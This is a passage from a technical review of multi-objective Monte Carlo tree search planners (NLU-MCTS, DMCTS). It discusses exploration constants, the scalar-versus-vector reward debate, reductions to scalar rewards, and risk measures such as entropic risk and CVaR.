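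C51 did badly here too. Hayes suspects that its 51 bins were too coarse, and the range he set for them supports this. It ran from −8 × 10²² to 0, which puts neighbouring bins 1.6 × 10²¹ apart. That spacing is larger in magnitude than DMCTS's final score and nearly eight times the gap between DMCTS and EUPG. C51 can represent an average between two bins by dividing the probability between them, but it cannot represent the shape of a distribution narrower than that spacing. Hayes kept 51 bins for consistency with the original work, although Bellemare and colleagues had noted that more bins might improve performance.

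### Did Thompson sampling make the difference?

NLU-MCTS and DMCTS differ only in how they explore, so Hayes credits Thompson sampling for DMCTS's better results. But the comparison is fair only if the UCB rule in NLU-MCTS had a suitable exploration constant, and in power dispatch it almost certainly did not.

Hayes used C = √2 in both tasks. If a planner has visited a decision node 1,000 times and tried one of its actions 10 times, the bonus for that action is

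√2 × √(ln 1000 / 10) ≈ 1.2

In power dispatch, this bonus is added to average utilities of around −10²¹, so it makes no practical difference. Hayes does not mention rescaling the utilities when he describes the experiment. If he didn't, NLU-MCTS tried each action once and then always chose the one with the highest average. It could therefore go a very long time without trying again an action whose first result was unlucky.

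DMCTS did not have this problem, partly because of its starting values. Each replicate begins with one imagined run with a utility of 1, which is better than any real result in this task. If an action always leads to a utility of −1.5 × 10²¹, a replicate that has recorded one real run averages it with the imagined one and estimates about −0.75 × 10²¹. The estimate falls to about −1.35 × 10²¹ after nine recorded runs and about −1.49 × 10²¹ after 99. Actions that DMCTS has seldom tried therefore look better than they are, by an amount that grows with the size of the utilities. In effect, this gave DMCTS an exploration bonus of the right scale, which NLU-MCTS lacked. The 14% difference between their final scores may be due more to this difference in exploration than to any advantage of random draws. Running NLU-MCTS with C near 10²¹ would have helped to separate the two explanations.

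Fishwood is the fairer comparison. Utilities there are small whole numbers, so a bonus of 1.2 can affect which action is chosen, and DMCTS still came first. This is some evidence in favour of Thompson sampling, but Hayes tried only one value of C, and a smaller one might have let NLU-MCTS match DMCTS. No policy can average more than about 1.54 in this task, so a bonus of 1.2 may be too large and could keep NLU-MCTS returning to inferior actions it has already tried several times.

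Hayes tested DMCTS's main setting, the number of replicates J, on a randomly generated problem with 20 states, two actions and two objectives. Each action could lead to any of eight next states, and the utility function was the sum of the squared objectives. He ran DMCTS with J set to 1, 2, 10, 100, 500 and 1,000. Performance was poor with one replicate, slightly better with two, much better with 10 and better again with 100. It did not improve above 100, and a separate timing test showed that the time needed for updates rises in proportion to J. Hayes suggests that other problems may need a different value.

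Hayes attributes the poor results at low J, the number of replicates, to a lack of exploration, since drawing at random from one or two replicates adds little variation. Lost data may also have contributed, because each replicate ignores about half of the simulated runs. A planner with one replicate learns only from the remaining half, while with 100 replicates almost every run is used by at least one of them. The improvement from J = 1 to J = 100 therefore does not measure the effect of exploration alone.

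## How general are the methods, and do they need vector rewards?

Both planners receive vector rewards, but their trees store only single numbers because they apply u before recording anything. An agent with a scalar reward, meaning one number per step, might therefore have been able to solve the same problems. Hayes argues in his thesis that vectors are the better general choice, but that argument fits his planners less well than it fits his other algorithms.

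### The argument for vectors

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence serves to maximise a scalar reward. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) disagreed in their reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*. Hayes, Roijers and Mannion are among its twelve authors, so Hayes is partly citing his own work when he cites the reply for support in his thesis. Much of the reply concerns animal intelligence and artificial general intelligence. Hayes sets aside artificial general intelligence and keeps the arguments about decision problems.

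One argument for vector rewards is that they are more general. A scalar is a vector with one entry, so an agent built for vectors can also handle scalar rewards, but the reverse supposedly isn't true. Another is that weighted sums, the usual way to combine several objectives into one reward, can miss a policy that a user would want. Suppose three policies return (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). With weights w and 1 − w, the better of the two extreme policies always scores at least 5, while the balanced one always scores 4. No weights will select the balanced policy, although a user who needs at least 3 of each objective would want it. Hayes adds that engineers tend to find weights by guessing, running the algorithm and adjusting until the behaviour looks right. The engineer then decides the trade-off, but may know little about the problem itself.

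The remaining argument for vector rewards is that preferences change. A scalar reward fixes the trade-off between objectives in advance, so an agent trained only on it must start learning again when the user's priorities shift. An agent that keeps the objectives separate can prepare policies for many trade-offs and switch between them immediately.

The point about weighted sums is correct, but it applies only to linear rewards, and scalar rewards can be nonlinear. Silver and colleagues had written that a scalar signal could also represent "risk-seeking or risk-averse utilities", which are nonlinear. Vamplew and colleagues also point out that no scalar can represent some lexicographic preferences, where any gain in one objective outweighs every possible gain in another. DMCTS has the same limit because its utility function u must return a single number.

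### Turning the problem into a scalar one

Röpke and colleagues prove that a scalar reward is enough whenever u is known and every run ends after a fixed number of steps, T. They start with the multi-objective problem and build a second one from it. A state in the second problem is a pair (s, q), where s is the original state and q is the accrued return, which starts at zero. Every step pays a scalar reward of 0 except the last, which pays u(q_T). Their Theorem 4.1 states that any policy that chooses its actions from s and q has the same value in both problems. The proof is short:

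E[u(R)] = E[u(q_T)] = E[r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T]

The first two expressions are equal because the accrued return at the end of a run is the whole return. The last two are equal because every scalar reward before the last is zero. The final expression is what an ordinary agent maximises. (Röpke and colleagues keep a discount factor in the second problem, which would shrink the final payment. The equality is exact without discounting, as in Hayes's experiments.)

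In Fishwood, the new state would consist of the agent's location, the step number and the fish and wood collected so far. The reward would be zero for the first 12 steps and the number of meals on the 13th. Any standard algorithm for scalar rewards could then work on it.

The agent can also be rewarded before the end of the episode. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* describes a version without discounting that rewards the agent at each step with the change in utility, u(q_{t+1}) − u(q_t). These rewards add up to u(R) − u(0), which ranks policies in the same way as u(R). In Fishwood, the agent would receive 1 whenever it had gathered enough for another meal. This reward would have given C51 a learning signal, provided its state included the accrued return.

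Röpke and colleagues note that this construction was already in common use and cite the article on the Hayes planners as an example. NLU-MCTS is in effect an ordinary UCB tree search on the second problem, and so is DMCTS apart from its exploration rule. Both planners therefore solve problems that a scalar reward can express, so the claim that scalar agents can't handle the vector case is wrong for these problems.

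Something still has to count fish and wood separately, so the vector has moved from the reward into the state, and the larger state is a drawback. This doesn't refute Silver and his co-authors, because they restricted only the reward to a single number, not the agent's observations.

Vector rewards matter under SER even when u is known. Suppose there is a single choice between (4, 0) and (0, 4), and u is the smaller entry of the average return. Either action alone gives a utility of 0, but a coin flip between them averages (2, 2), for a utility of 2. With a scalar reward, a coin flip can never be better than both of the actions it mixes, so no scalar reward reproduces this preference. *Optimizing Return Distributions* shows more generally that if an objective is not an expected utility, no scalar reward is equivalent to it, even with the accrued return in the state. But ESR, which NLU-MCTS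 and DMCTS optimise, is an expected utility. For these planners, the reason to use vectors is that a user's utility function may be unknown or may change.

### When the utility function is unknown or changes

DMCTS can't help those users, because everything it stores depends on one u. A programmer could save the return vector of every simulated run and rescore them later with a new u, but the old u would have directed the search, so it might barely have explored the actions that the new u favours.

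Hayes covers unknown utility functions in the later chapters of his thesis, where he shows that average return vectors are not enough to decide which policies to keep. For example, in his two lotteries, L1 has the higher mean on both objectives, so a method that compares means would discard L2, even though the user with the sum-of-squares utility prefers L2 under ESR.

Hayes's alternative is to keep whole distributions and compare them by stochastic dominance. With one objective, policy A dominates policy B if A's return is at least as likely as B's to exceed any given threshold, and more likely to exceed at least one. Every user who prefers more to less will then find A at least as good, so the planner can safely drop B. Hayes extends this idea to several objectives and uses it in multi-objective distributional value iteration, which computes a set of policies for the user to choose from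 later. Röpke, Hayes and others continued this work in 2023 with *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*. These methods make better use of vector rewards than DMCTS does, but they store many distributions, while DMCTS needs only running averages.

Some changes of preference can be handled much more simply. *Optimizing Return Distributions* uses the example of an agent that should collect an exact number of apples. The utility is −|x|, where x is the accrued return the agent starts with plus the number of apples it collects. If the agent starts at −3, the best total is three apples, and if it starts at −2, the best total is two. One trained agent can handle both requests because only the starting value differs. The paper's learning agent, DηN, used the same method in the video game Pong, where a single trained agent could aim for different specific scores.

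Röpke and colleagues designed Distributional Search with Complex Objectives (DISCO), a planner for broader changes. It builds on AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by training a neural network to imitate the good moves found by tree search, then using the improved network to guide the next search. AlphaZero's network also predicts a single value for each state. DISCO replaces that prediction with a network that generates possible return vectors. To value a state, it draws many vectors, applies u to each and averages the results.

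Röpke and colleagues compared DISCO with scalar versions of AlphaZero and Gumbel AlphaZero, a variant that does well with few simulations. The scalar versions used the construction from Theorem 4.1. One test was Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. With a linear utility that put 99% of the weight on treasure, the best choice was the furthest one, worth 124 and 19 steps away. The other utility was a weighted minimum:

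u = min(treasure/2, (50 − steps)/8)

This gives the furthest treasure a score of about 3.9, but a treasure worth 16 that is only nine steps away scores 5.1. No weighted sum would select that nearer treasure.

DISCO did about as well as the scalar versions on both utilities, including when the environment replaced a quarter of the submarine's moves with random ones. The other test was SameGame, a puzzle in which the player clears groups of coloured tiles and each colour is a separate objective. The two approaches again did similarly when the utility was the sum of the colour scores. But when it was the lowest colour score, scalar Gumbel AlphaZero learned a significantly better policy than the DISCO version, and Röpke and colleagues could not yet explain why.

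The comparison used only five repetitions, and DISCO received its vector reward only at the end of each run, although it can also use rewards given during a run. Still, the tests provided no evidence that learning vector returns improves performance when u is known. Any benefit would have to come from switching to a new u, which Röpke and colleagues proposed but did not test.

To switch with less computation, their agent looks one step ahead. For each action, it samples the next state, draws return vectors from the trained network and scores them with the new u. But the network still predicts returns under the old policy, so the agent reconsiders only its current action and assumes that it will later behave as before. The agent can instead be trained further. Röpke and colleagues prove a bound on how much the best achievable utility can rise when u changes, and a similar argument limits the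 gain from retraining. If the old and new utility functions never differ by more than 0.1, an agent that was optimal for the old one can gain at most 0.2 by retraining.

### What the planners need from the environment

NLU-MCTS and DMCTS need a simulator that can start from the agent's current situation and produce realistic results. For a hospital patient, someone would have to build that simulator, and its errors would affect the resulting plans. An agent can also learn a model from data, or do without one. DηN, like EUPG before it, learns directly from experience and takes the accrued return as an input to its network.

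The planners also need rewards that repeat exactly and a limited number of actions, since they try every action at a node before choosing among them. Hayes lists discrete states and actions among the limitations of his thesis. One could simply round continuous rewards when matching nodes, while still applying u to the exact total. Runs with slightly different past rewards would then share a node, so the chosen actions would suit each run slightly less well. Neural networks, as in DISCO and DηN, are a more thorough solution because they can estimate values for accrued returns absent from their training data.

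Both planners simulate to the end of a run, so an endless task would need a cut-off. In theory, distributional dynamic programming can optimise any expected utility when runs end and there is no discounting. For endless discounted tasks, the guarantee in *Optimizing Return Distributions* requires that the utility never changes too steeply and that discounting doesn't alter the user's preferences. Taking the smaller of two totals meets both conditions, squaring the return fails the first, and Fishwood's rounding down fails both.

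### Guarantees

Hayes and colleagues claim that their planners find "good policies", but they don't prove that either planner approaches the best policy as the number of simulations grows. Convergence may be fairly easy to prove for NLU-MCTS. Other researchers have proved it for ordinary tree searches of the same family, and Theorem 4.1 turns the ESR problem into an ordinary one. Those proofs should extend to NLU-MCTS if the utilities are bounded and the exploration bonus suits their scale, though the bonus did not suit it in power dispatch. DMCTS would need a separate proof because it uses bootstrap draws to explore.

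Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, prove convergence for one particular attitude to risk. The entropic risk measure of a random cost z is

ERM_β(z) = (1/β) ln E[e^(βz)]

where a larger β means more caution. As β approaches zero, the measure approaches the average cost. At β = 0.01, the workshop paper's bet on winning 40 or losing 20 counts as a sure gain of only 5.6 instead of its average of 10, and at β = 0.1 it is as bad as a sure loss of 13.1.

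Minimising this measure is the same as maximising the expected value of −e^(−βR), where R is the return, because the logarithm doesn't change which policy is best. This problem is therefore a special case of ESR. Santos and colleagues acknowledge that the Hayes method can handle it with the right utility function, but note that the 2023 article reports no results for such a function. The 2021 papers did test one, 1 − e^(−r), which is the same utility with β = 1 and a constant added.

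Santos and colleagues add a proof that the estimate at the root of their search converges to the best achievable value. Their search stores entropic estimates instead of averages, and its exploration bonus grows faster with the number of visits than the logarithmic bonus in NLU-MCTS. In the one-step problems on which they build the proof, the error after n simulations shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the bound also contains a factor of e^(2βR), where R here is the largest possible cost. This factor is about 7 when βR is 1 and about 22,000 when βR is 5, so the guarantee becomes very weak for cautious users who face large costs.

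A follow-up, *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the problem that Hayes studied. It extends the search to objectives that depend on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action, including nonlinear functions of several total costs. The agent keeps a running record of its visits, much as the Hayes planners track the accrued return, and the search again converges to the best value. With β close to zero, the objective is close to ESR. The paper also shows that, for endless discounted tasks, planning only H steps ahead adds at most 8Lγ^H to the error, where L measures how sharply the objective can change. With γ = 0.9 and H = 50, this is about 0.04L.

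In one of their tests, an agent on a slippery grid tried to bring home two resources while avoiding enemies. At β = 0.125 its average cost was 0.16, but enemies defeated it in a small fraction of runs. At β = 8 enemies never defeated it, but in 82% of runs it brought home nothing or only the less important resource, and its median cost was about 0.87. For comparison, the researchers had an exact solution only when costs were linear. NLU-MCTS would have been a natural baseline for the multi-objective tests, since entropic risk applied to a nonlinear utility is still an expected utility.

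Their guarantee holds for some choice of exploration constants, but the user still has to find them. It also assumes discrete states and actions, and the researchers leave large or continuous state spaces to future work.

### Risk beyond expected utility

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over a worst fraction τ of outcomes, is not an expected utility. An example from *Optimizing Return Distributions*, with τ = ½, shows why. A sure 0 has a CVaR of 0. A gamble with equal odds of −1 and 2 has a CVaR of −1, because its worst half is always −1, so a user who maximises CVaR prefers the sure 0. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the user gets their chosen option or receives 2. The sure option still has a CVaR of 0. The gamble now returns −1 only a quarter of the time, so its worst half mixes −1 and 2 equally and averages 0.5. The user now prefers the gamble. An expected-utility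 maximiser would never switch, because the added chance of receiving 2 is the same for both options.

NLU-MCTS and DMCTS can't optimise CVaR with a single fixed u, but they could do it with several. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 how to break the problem into expected-utility problems, using the identity

CVaR_τ(R) = max over b of { b − E[max(b − R, 0)]/τ }

For any fixed threshold b, the expression in braces is an expected utility that penalises returns below b. A planner could solve the problem for many values of b and keep the policy with the highest score. It would have to use that policy's b for the whole run, because choosing a new one at each step would change the objective. *Optimizing Return Distributions* proves that a fine enough grid of thresholds gets arbitrarily close to the best CVaR, if the method solves the problem accurately for each threshold. The Hayes planners would need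 another full search for each extra threshold.

Some rules don't reduce to expected utility even in this way. One rule in the same paper treats any chance of a negative return as equally unacceptable, so a policy that loses money once in a million runs is as bad as one that always does. No scalar reward produces that ranking, although there is only one objective. In practice this makes little difference, because an agent that maximises the probability of a non-negative return will find a completely safe policy if there is one, and if there isn't, the rule ranks all policies equally. A planner that relies on random simulations could still miss a one-in-a-million loss and treat the policy as safe.
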